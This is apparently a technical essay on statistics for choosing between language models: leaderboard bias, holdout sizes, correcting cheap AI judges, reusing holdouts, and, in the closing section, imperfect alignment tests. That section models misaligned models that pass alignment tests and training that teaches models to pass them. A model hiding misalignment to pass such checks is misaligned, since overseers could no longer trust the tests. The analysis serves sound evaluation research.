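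They also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is harder to explain by luck alone. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, argues that the simulation mixes real differences like this one with sampling noise, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help a company find its best model. The objection is fair, because choosing the top variant gives voters a model they like better to the extent that the variants really differ.

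But voters may prefer answers that are less useful. LMArena's point that fresh votes soon remove the bias applies only to bias that comes from luck. If voters favour long, neatly formatted answers, new voters will too. The adjustment for length and formatting addresses part of this problem.

There is also a dispute about fairness, because a company that tests many variants can outrank a company that has better models on average but enters only once. Singh and colleagues wanted every private result published and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. LMArena answered that any company may test as many as capacity allows. Willison objected that hiding the scores of unpublished variants encourages companies to game the leaderboard.

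LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test multiple variants privately and shares the results only with the developer. Under its policy, last updated in April 2026, a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes.

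Adding new votes to the old ones reduces the bias from luck but does not remove it. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. Computing the public score from the new votes alone would remove the bias.

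## How many true labels it takes to pick the better model

A holdout with true labels could have prevented several of these mistakes, but such labels are expensive. The number a developer needs depends mainly on how far apart the candidates are on the true objective and how often they disagree. The calculations below assume that the holdout is a random sample of deployment cases.

### Two candidates on the same cases

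Suppose an expert marks models A and B on their answers to the same n questions. Each question scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is A's measured lead, and its expected value is the true accuracy gap, G. If D is the share of questions on which only one model is right, each score has variance D − G², so the measured lead has a standard error of √((D − G²)/n).

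To guard against luck, the developer can require a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors. If the candidates are equally good, A gets such a lead only 5% of the time. If A is better, it passes this test 80% of the time when the true gap is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Setting G equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 6.18 × (D − G²) / G².

In the earlier example, checkpoint A answers 80% of questions correctly and B answers 75%. Suppose A alone is right on 10% of questions and B alone on 5%, so D is 15%. Then n = 6.18 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 365. With the same D and a gap of 1 point, n is about 9,300.

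| True gap | Cases for a significant lead, D = 15% | Cases for a significant lead, D = 35% | Cases for the better candidate to score higher 95% of the time, D = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 210 | 40 |
| 5 points | 365 | 860 | 160 |
| 2 points | 2,300 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 9,300 | 21,600 | 4,100 |

The last column applies to a developer who must deploy one of the two models and picks the one with the higher score. With 100 questions, that developer picks A about 90% of the time, about as often as the cheap judge led to choosing B. If D is 15%, a development set of 50 examples, like LIMA's, can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

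Scoring both candidates on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If each checkpoint answered its own random questions, the variances of the two scores would sum to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475, and the developer would need about 860 questions for each. With shared questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. Sharing reduces the number needed because the candidates make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, D would be 35%, and the developer would still need about 860 shared questions.

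Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason and gives a formula that also covers graded scores. In one example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. That figure uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference in scores, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730. Miller uses a two-sided test, which looks for a lead in either direction and needs about 27% more cases than the one-sided test above.

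The true judgement is often a person's preference between two answers. If there are no ties, every case favours one model, so D is 1. It takes about 610 votes to establish that people prefer one model 55% of the time, a gap of 10 points, and about 3,900 if they prefer it 52% of the time.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A and B differ in correctness on only about 55 of the 365 questions. If a program can compare their answers, as with multiple-choice questions, the expert can skip every question where the answers match. That leaves 55 to 110 questions to label, depending on how often the two models give different wrong answers.

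*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) tested this shortcut in 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling the cases where the models disagreed settled every choice based on accuracy. It settled none of the choices based on a metric that penalises confident errors more heavily, because two models can give identical answers and still score differently on that metric. The metric matters if the model will handle only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Even someone who knew in advance which labels would be most useful would have needed 56% to 57% of the labels on average.

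A program can also choose which disagreements to label first. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) first treat the candidates' combined prediction as a provisional answer to each case. Their program then repeatedly picks the case whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. On more than half of 26 classification tasks, it found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80% it did so with fewer than 100.

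But the method did much worse than random labelling on two tasks where one class was far more common than the other. On one of them, it eventually selected a model that gave the same answer every time, so it is a risky way to compare models on rare failures. The labelled cases also aren't a random sample, so the selected model's accuracy on them doesn't estimate its accuracy in deployment.

### More than two candidates

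With more candidates, it is more likely that one will score well by luck. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is large enough however the scores are distributed. Under this inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²), and the same bound applies to falling short by t or more.

Suppose every candidate's score is within ε/2 of its true accuracy. The winner's true accuracy is then at most ε/2 below its score, which is at least as high as the best candidate's score, which is at most ε/2 below that candidate's true accuracy. So the winner is at most ε worse than the best. With K candidates, this can fail in 2K ways, because each score can be too high or too low, and each has a probability of at most e^(−nε²/2). To keep the total at or below δ, the developer needs

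n = (2/ε²) × ln(2K/δ).

For 10 candidates, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the developer needs 800 × ln 400, or about 4,800, labeled cases. The number of candidates matters little, and 1,000 of them would need only about 8,500 cases. The developer must fix the candidates before looking at the labels.

The bound of 4,800 is much larger than 365 because it assumes the worst possible variance and leaves out the benefit of testing the candidates on the same cases. If nine rivals each trail the best candidate by 5 points and disagree with it as often as B does with A, the normal approximation gives about 380 shared cases to be 95% confident that none of them scores higher than the best. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, guarantees the same confidence with about 690. A developer who doesn't know how often the candidates disagree can use 4,800 as a safe upper limit for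 planning.

### When labellers disagree

Expert labels contain mistakes too. If a share q of the labels is correct and the mistakes are random, the expected measured gap on a two-class task is (2q − 1) × G, so when q is 80%, a 5-point gap shrinks to an expected 3 points. Label mistakes don't change how often the models disagree, so D stays at 15%, and the number of cases needed rises from 365 to about 1,020.

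Developers often collect three labels per case and take the majority, which raises label accuracy from 80% to about 90%. The visible gap between the models is then about 4 points, and 585 cases are enough. But labelling each of those cases three times takes about 1,760 labels, compared with 1,020 if each case gets one. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that one label per case is the best use of a large enough labelling budget, and a search over nearly five billion combinations of settings suggests that the same holds for small budgets.

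The proof doesn't apply when cases are expensive to prepare, as they may be if each requires a long run by an AI agent. In the example above, three labels per case become the cheaper option once preparing a case costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. The proof also doesn't apply when mistakes systematically favour the worse model.

### Gains from real validation sets

The value of a larger holdout also depends on how much the real candidates differ. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this for checkpoints from the same training run. They used 60 runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints, in which language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to solve math problems from example answers.

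The study compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint, using between 32 and about 310 validation examples. The first picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The second, called agreement, needs no labels and picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among all the checkpoints in the run. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. The study tested each chosen checkpoint on separate questions and compared it with the last checkpoint.

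They then repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, using 32 or 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. They fixed the procedure before training these models and chose the checkpoints before scoring them on the test questions. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns are for the largest validation sets.

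| Task and rule | Gain from enlarging the validation set | Compared with choosing by loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
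| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing a checkpoint by loss was worse than keeping the last one. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than choosing by loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. With only 32 mathematics examples, choosing by accuracy was 0.31 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint (−0.71 to 0.06), and enlarging the validation set only closed that gap. In a further test with 1,024 separate mathematics questions, its estimated advantage over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, but the interval included zero (−0.36 to 1.34).

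The sample-size formula helps explain this. If two checkpoints disagree on 15% of questions, their measured difference on 310 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. In a larger set of 75 runs, the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy beat the last checkpoint by only 0.97 points on average, and some of that lead was luck. Checkpoints chosen by their accuracy on half of the test questions beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

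These results support keeping the last checkpoint by default in short supervised fine-tuning runs. The updates in these runs shrank steadily towards zero, which probably helped the last checkpoint. In runs against a reward model, the true score can fall far below its peak, and even a small gold holdout can be enough to detect the drop. The 119 Waterbirds pictures in *Just Train Twice* were also enough to choose between settings, because the settings differed by tens of points on the rare group.

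### Error bars on small evaluations

A developer should report the uncertainty of the difference between two candidate models as well as that of each score. The usual 95% interval is the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is too narrow if the cases are not independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

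In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) scored a model on sets of 100 mathematics problems made from templates, each of which produces many variants of one problem. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates. For the ten-template sets, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

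The standard correction multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per source and r is the correlation between cases from the same source. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for r, ten variants per template multiply the requirement by 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same code repository, r was much lower, at around 0.04. To compare two models, the developer should calculate r from the differences between their scores, because subtracting the scores cancels some of the shared difficulty.

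Developers who write many variants of a few test scenarios should therefore write more scenarios instead. Sampling several answers to each question can also help if the model's answers vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7, after the same correction to the variance. This works well if a program can mark every answer against one reference, but if an expert has to mark each answer, the time is better spent marking answers to new questions.

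These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many cases approximately follow a bell curve. That approximation can also fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is modest, but it grows with fewer questions or with scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%.

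For single scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% in this case, or a Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy as equally likely before the results are counted. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for some questions being harder for both models. A simpler calculation uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose A alone is right on 10 of 100 questions and B alone on 5. If every possible split between them was equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 89%. A developer can choose A on that basis without claiming that the difference is statistically significant.

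### Failures too rare to appear

For harmful behaviour, the developer may need to know that a model almost never does something, and a small holdout will often contain no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper 95% limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n.

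If a model has no failures in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. To show that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the developer therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so the developer would need about 4,700 or 6,300 cases for the same bound.

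Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. The researchers wrote that if none of these patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But they expected about 16 such problems in this population, so they added a comparison group.

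*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that the meaning of zero events depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If a judge catches only half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 clean cases come from teenagers, the failure rate for teenagers could still be as high as 2%.

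Testing several candidates weakens the guarantee. If ten models each fail on average once in 1,000 cases, and each is tested on its own 3,000 cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one has no failures. To keep this chance below 5%, the developer needs about 5,300 cases per model. A strict test will also reject some good models, since a model that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000.

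Showing that one model fails less often than another takes even more data. If the models fail on 1 and 2 in 1,000 cases and never on the same case, D is 0.3% and the gap is 0.1 percentage points, so the paired formula gives about 18,500 cases. Deliberately difficult prompts produce more failures and can reduce the number of cases needed, but having no failures on them doesn't bound a model's failure rate in ordinary use.

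### How large to make the holdout

The table gives sizes for a holdout of independent, correctly labelled cases. The first two rows assume the candidates disagree on 15% of cases.

| Purpose | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Coarse choice between two candidates 5 to 10 points apart | 90 to 365 |
| Fine choice between two candidates 1 to 2 points apart | 2,300 to 9,300 |
| Showing that one model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 with no failures |
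| Showing that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is lower than one of 2 in 1,000 | Up to 18,500 |

Few developers can afford thousands of expert judgements to choose between two similar candidates, and they may not need them. If a developer picks the candidate with the higher measured score, the expected regret is the true gap between the candidates multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one. This stays small because a large gap is easy to detect, and little performance is lost by missing a tiny one. Under the normal approximation, the expected regret is at most 0.17 standard errors of the measured difference, whatever the true gap. With 400 cases and 15% disagreement, this limit is about a third of a percentage point.

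Low regret in average accuracy is not enough if the candidates differ in how often they cause serious harm. A few hundred random cases can pick a good model for ordinary use, but even if a model has no serious failures in 400 cases, its true rate of serious failure could still be 1 in 133.

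## Adding proxy scores to a small gold holdout, and using the holdout repeatedly

A developer may be able to afford only a few hundred expert labels, while a cheap judge can score thousands of answers in minutes. The judge's average score is more precise than the experts' but, unlike theirs, may be biased. A statistical correction can combine the two averages, though it often saves fewer expert labels than developers might hope.

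### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the basic method. The judge scores N cases that have no expert label. The judge and an expert then both score n gold cases, and the average difference between them estimates the judge's systematic error. The developer subtracts it:

estimate = judge's average on the N cases − average of (judge's score − expert's score) on the n gold cases.

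The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. Its variance is

V(judge) / N + V(error) / n,

where V(judge) is the variance of the judge's scores from case to case, and V(error) is the variance of the difference between the judge's score and the expert's. When N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from V(error). A judge that gives every answer the same undeserved bonus does no harm, because V(error) is then zero.

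Checkpoint A from the earlier example answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge passes all of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Suppose the samples match these rates exactly. The judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers. Among 200 gold cases, the judge passes 168 and the expert accepts 160, so the judge's estimated error is 8/200, or 4 points. Subtracting it from 84% gives a corrected score of 80%. The variance of this score is 0.1344/10,000 + 0.0384/200, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 2.8 points, and matching 1.4 points with expert labels alone would take about 780 of them.

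The gold cases must be a random sample from the same population as the other cases, and the developer must not have used them to build the judge. If the developer rewrites the judge's instructions until its scores match the expert's on the gold cases, the judge's measured error on those cases will be smaller than its error on the other cases.

### Each candidate needs its own correction

The judge passes 90% of checkpoint B's answers, but only 75% are right. On 200 gold cases, it passes 180 answers and the expert accepts 150, so B's correction is 15 points. That lowers B's score to 75%, behind A's 80%. If the developer had measured the judge's error only on A and subtracted 4 points from both scores, B would still have led by 86 to 80.

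*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case in which the judge's error depends on the candidate. A judge model answers yes-or-no questions, and the developer marks better models against its answers. If every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, each additional right answer contradicts the judge's, so the best candidate gets the lowest score. A milder version occurred on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Llama answers 79% of the questions correctly, but it ranked the ten leading models of mid-2024 in a very different order from the true one.

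A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out. If the judge agrees with experts on 95% of each model's answers, its score for a model can still be up to 5 points too high or too low. Its scores are then certain to rank two models correctly only if the true gap between them is more than 10 points.

Correcting each score separately gives the right order on average, but it may not make the comparison much more precise. The table compares ways to estimate A's lead over B using 200 gold questions per checkpoint, plus 10,000 judge scores per checkpoint for the methods that use the judge. It assumes that only A is right on 10% of questions and only B is right on 5%, and that the judge is no more likely to pass one checkpoint's wrong answer when it has passed the other's.

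| Method | Standard error of A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, different questions for each checkpoint | 4.2 points | 88% |
| Corrected judge scores, different questions | 2.9 points | 96% |
| Expert labels, same questions | 2.7 points | 97% |
| Corrected judge scores, same questions | 2.7 points | 97% |
| Corrected judge scores with the best weight, same questions | 2.3 points | 99% |

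Testing both checkpoints on the same questions helps more than adding 10,000 judge scores for each. The judge predicts A's score well, but it makes so many mistakes about B that its scores do little to predict which checkpoint is right on a particular question.

The last row uses an improvement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, which gives the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = expert's average on the gold cases + λ × (judge's average on the N cases − judge's average on the gold cases).

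With λ = 0 the developer ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula is the original one. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The best weight is

λ = covariance of the judge's and expert's scores / [(1 + n/N) × V(judge)].

To estimate A's lead, the developer applies these formulas to the differences between the two checkpoints' scores. The best weight is then about 0.5, and the 200 gold questions with proxy scores added give an estimate about as precise as 280 gold questions alone. In practice, the developer estimates the weight from the data. With enough gold questions, the result is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone.

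With practically unlimited judge scores and the best weight, the number of gold cases needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's. For the lead of A over B, r² is 0.29, so about 260 shared questions are needed instead of the 365 calculated earlier. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such studies and warns that treating a judge's verdicts as expert labels leads to samples that are too small.

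### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Developers most need help with judging when a new model is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much judge scores can help in that case. If the judge's verdicts on a model are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's own answers are, no unbiased method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many judge scores the developer collects. The proof covers right-or-wrong scores, a random sample of gold cases, and methods that don't model how the scores depend on the question.

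To see why, suppose a model is right 80% of the time. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the expert 80% of the time. Any judge that agrees with the expert no more often than that must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. The most useful such judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 20% of the total, and an equal number of right ones. The developer then knows that the 60% of answers the judge passed are right, but each rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

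With the judge, the variance left for the expert to resolve is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 per gold case, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without it. Each gold label used with the judge is therefore worth 1.6 gold labels used alone. For a model with accuracy b, this ratio is 2b, which approaches 2 as b approaches 1.

The limit is higher when judging a task is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, adding its scores can cut the number of gold labels needed by up to a factor of four. In the example, the judge was wrong on only 4% of A's answers, while A was wrong on 20%, so estimating A's own score took far fewer gold labels.

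A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the judge saves any gold labels either. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge rejects a random 10% of its answers. The judge agrees with the expert 82% of the time and its average error is zero, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. The developer doesn't know the average error is zero, and measuring it takes as many gold labels as measuring the model's accuracy directly.

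Dorner and colleagues also calculated, on real data, how much a judge's scores could at best increase the effective number of gold labels. On MMLU, the increase was less than twofold except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also less than twofold for all the models on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but didn't raise the factor above two for models as good as the judge. In the earlier applications of this correction that they reviewed, the factor was rarely above 1.5.

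These judges are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model, so it also applies to a newer judge assessing a model that is better than it is. Likewise, if crowd workers are less accurate than the model they assess, their labels can't replace more than half of the experts' labels.

### Choosing which cases to label

A developer can also save labels by choosing the cases that the expert sees. The program by Kay and colleagues does this for classification, where two answers either match or don't. Written answers rarely match exactly, so Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, measure how similar they are instead. Their method, Select-LLM, starts by treating all candidates as equally likely to be the best and then repeats three steps:

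1. For every unlabelled question, the program averages the similarity between each pair of candidates' answers, with more weight on pairs that are both likely to be the best. It selects the question with the lowest average.
2. An expert supplies the correct answer.
3. The program multiplies each candidate's probability of being the best by e^(s/τ), where s is the similarity between its answer and the expert's and τ controls how fast the probabilities change. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

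The weights keep the program from wasting labels on candidates that are unlikely to be the best. Suppose two candidates each have a 48% chance of being the best and a third has 4%. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, a question that separates the two leaders has a weighted average similarity of 0.50, while one on which only the third candidate differs has 0.92. The program picks the first question because its average is lower.

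Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this with 156 models on 23 datasets. From each dataset they drew 1,000 random samples of 200 to 1,000 questions, and counted the labels needed to find the best model in every sample. Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on each dataset. When any model within 1% of the best score was acceptable, it needed fewer labels on 22 of the 23 datasets.

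However, stopping labelling too early can lead to selecting a much worse model. On a set of school mathematics problems, when Select-LLM had enough labels to pick the best model 70% of the time, its choice in the worst 5% of samples scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.4% for random labelling. With enough labels for 80% success, the figure for Select-LLM fell to 2.2%.

The "best" model here is the one that scores highest on the sampled questions, which may not perform best in deployment. The method also assumes the labels are reliable, and the experiments didn't include human preferences. Because the program doesn't choose cases at random, the developer can't simply reuse those cases to correct a judge.

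### How feedback wears out a holdout

The sample sizes given so far are for a developer who chooses all the candidates before seeing any gold scores. But developers often look at a score, change the model and test again on the same cases, so each new candidate depends partly on chance features of those cases.

An invented example shows how quickly reusing a holdout can make its scores misleading. Suppose 101 models answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. On a holdout of 400 questions, the luckiest scores about 56%. The developer then uses all 101 scores, reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote. The vote is right on about 66% of the holdout questions, but still on only 50% of new ones. With 50,000 holdout questions, the same procedure would score only about 51.4% on the holdout.

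Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each from an artificial problem whose true error they could calculate. They tuned a classifier's hyperparameters on each dataset by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The average cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 tuning steps and then slowly rose. The validation cases came from the right population and had the right labels, so the rise came from reusing a small sample.

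They found the same problem in 13 standard datasets. They compared a simple classifier, with one sensitivity setting for all inputs, to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can imitate the simple one, so its best settings are at least as good. But the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, while the flexible version did on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases, the flexible version had the better validation score, 37.0 against 42.6 (lower is better), but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

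Large public benchmarks have held up much better under repeated use. Recht and colleagues retested ImageNet classifiers on new images after the field had spent years tuning against the same ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points. Different classifiers also make many of the same mistakes, so one is less likely to score highest by luck. A gold holdout of 400 cases has a standard error about eleven times as large, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence that such a small holdout could stay reliable under similar repeated use.

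Evidence on language models is more worrying for small validation sets. In the fine-tuning runs by Chang and colleagues, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points, but choosing by accuracy on about 310 validation cases gave no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. This was a single round of selection, and no new candidates were designed in response to the scores.

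### A holdout that reveals little

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose limiting what the developer learns from each test. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the developer never sees the holdout and can only submit candidates to a program. The developer sets a threshold, such as one percentage point, and a budget for how often the program may reveal a holdout score. For each candidate, the program then does the following:

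1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it reports the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is larger, it reports the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
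5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single holdout case has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy, so the developer can't gradually fit a model to individual cases. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them draw on the budget.

Any other easily obtained estimate can replace the training score, so a developer could use the judge's score. The program would check every candidate against the gold labels but reveal a gold score only when the judge's score was far from it.

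However, the guarantee is useless for a small gold holdout. The theorem requires about 4 million cases for ten candidates, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,200 cases for ten candidates fixed in advance, with the same tolerance and confidence. Thresholdout may well work with fewer cases than the theorem requires, but a developer with 400 labels can't rely on the proof.

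### How many looks a small holdout can bear

Another argument by Dwork and colleagues is more useful here because it only requires counting the possible answers. Suppose the developer learns only whether each new candidate beats the current model by more than a fixed margin. After three such looks there are eight possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different fourth candidate. Ten looks can involve 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible comparisons. The developer can keep the chance of any false improvement below 5% by setting the margin wide enough that each comparison has at most a 5%/1,023 chance of producing one.

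The table gives the margin for a holdout of 400 cases, using the normal approximation and assuming the two models disagree on 15% of cases.

| Number of looks | Margin if the comparisons are fixed in advance | Margin if each candidate can depend on earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points | 10.3 points |

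A candidate that is truly 5 points better would pass the one-look margin about 83% of the time, the five-look margin in the last column 36% of the time, and the ten-look margin only 9% of the time. A gold holdout of 400 cases is therefore enough for about five looks if the developer wants this guarantee and wants to detect improvements of around 7 points or more. For a 5-point improvement, it is enough for one or two.

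The margins in the last column hold even for the worst possible use of the answers, and ordinary tuning is probably less harmful. The developer can also get more looks by stopping at the first success. Every answer before then is "no", so only one sequence of answers is possible and the margins in the middle column apply. Twenty looks then require a margin of 5.4 points instead of 10.3.

Exact scores use up the holdout much faster than pass-or-fail results. A score out of 400 has 401 possible values, so in the worst case it reveals as much as eight or nine yes-or-no answers. It is safer for someone outside the development team to hold the gold labels and report only whether a candidate passed.

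Developers can use proxy scores and a separate development set for daily tuning, and reserve the gold holdout for a few finalists. Once they reach the limit on how often they can use the holdout, they can move its cases into the development set and label new ones. Like new votes on Chatbot Arena, new cases remove the advantage a candidate gained by luck, but they don't remove errors in the labels.

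## Choosing among models with imperfect alignment tests

Developers of advanced language models want to choose an aligned model, meaning one that acts as they intend even in situations they never tested. Nobody can check this directly, whereas in most of the earlier examples an expert could say whether an answer was right. So developers rely on alignment tests, such as fictional dilemmas that give a model an opportunity to do harm, but a misaligned model will sometimes pass. They can train a model to pass such a test, or keep the test out of training and discard finished models that fail it.

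### A test as a filter and as a target

Suppose that 10% of a developer's attempts to train an aligned model succeed, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of them pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the starting rate. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 training runs for each pass.

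Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. If a small change to a misaligned model's parameters would make it pass, training will probably find that change. Almost every finished model then passes, and the probability that one is aligned stays at 10%. The test's error rates still apply when the developer only uses it to filter finished models, but they can change when training alters the models until they pass.

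Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models are nine times as likely as misaligned ones to pass, so the odds for a model that passes are even. Filtering helps much less if only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

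If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the ratio rises from 9 to 81, and a model that passes both tests has a 90% probability of being aligned. It takes about 11 training runs to get such a model. But if the two tests share a blind spot and pass exactly the same models, the probability stays at 50%.

When a developer combines several kinds of evidence, their combined strength depends on whether they would fail in different ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the specific training the models received, and the alignment assessment. These grounds may share a weakness, because Anthropic uses Claude models extensively as graders and monitors in both training and evaluation.

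### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The calculation treats attempts as independent. But one company's training runs share data, methods and staff, so if one attempt fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

The table gives the probability that the first model to pass the test is aligned, after different numbers of models have failed it. In every column, a single attempt has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that 20% of attempts succeed and a 50% chance that none do. In the last column, there is a 10% chance that every attempt succeeds and a 90% chance that none do. The test's errors on different models are independent in every column.

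| Models that failed before the first pass | Independent attempts | 20% succeed or none do | All succeed or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% | Practically 0% |
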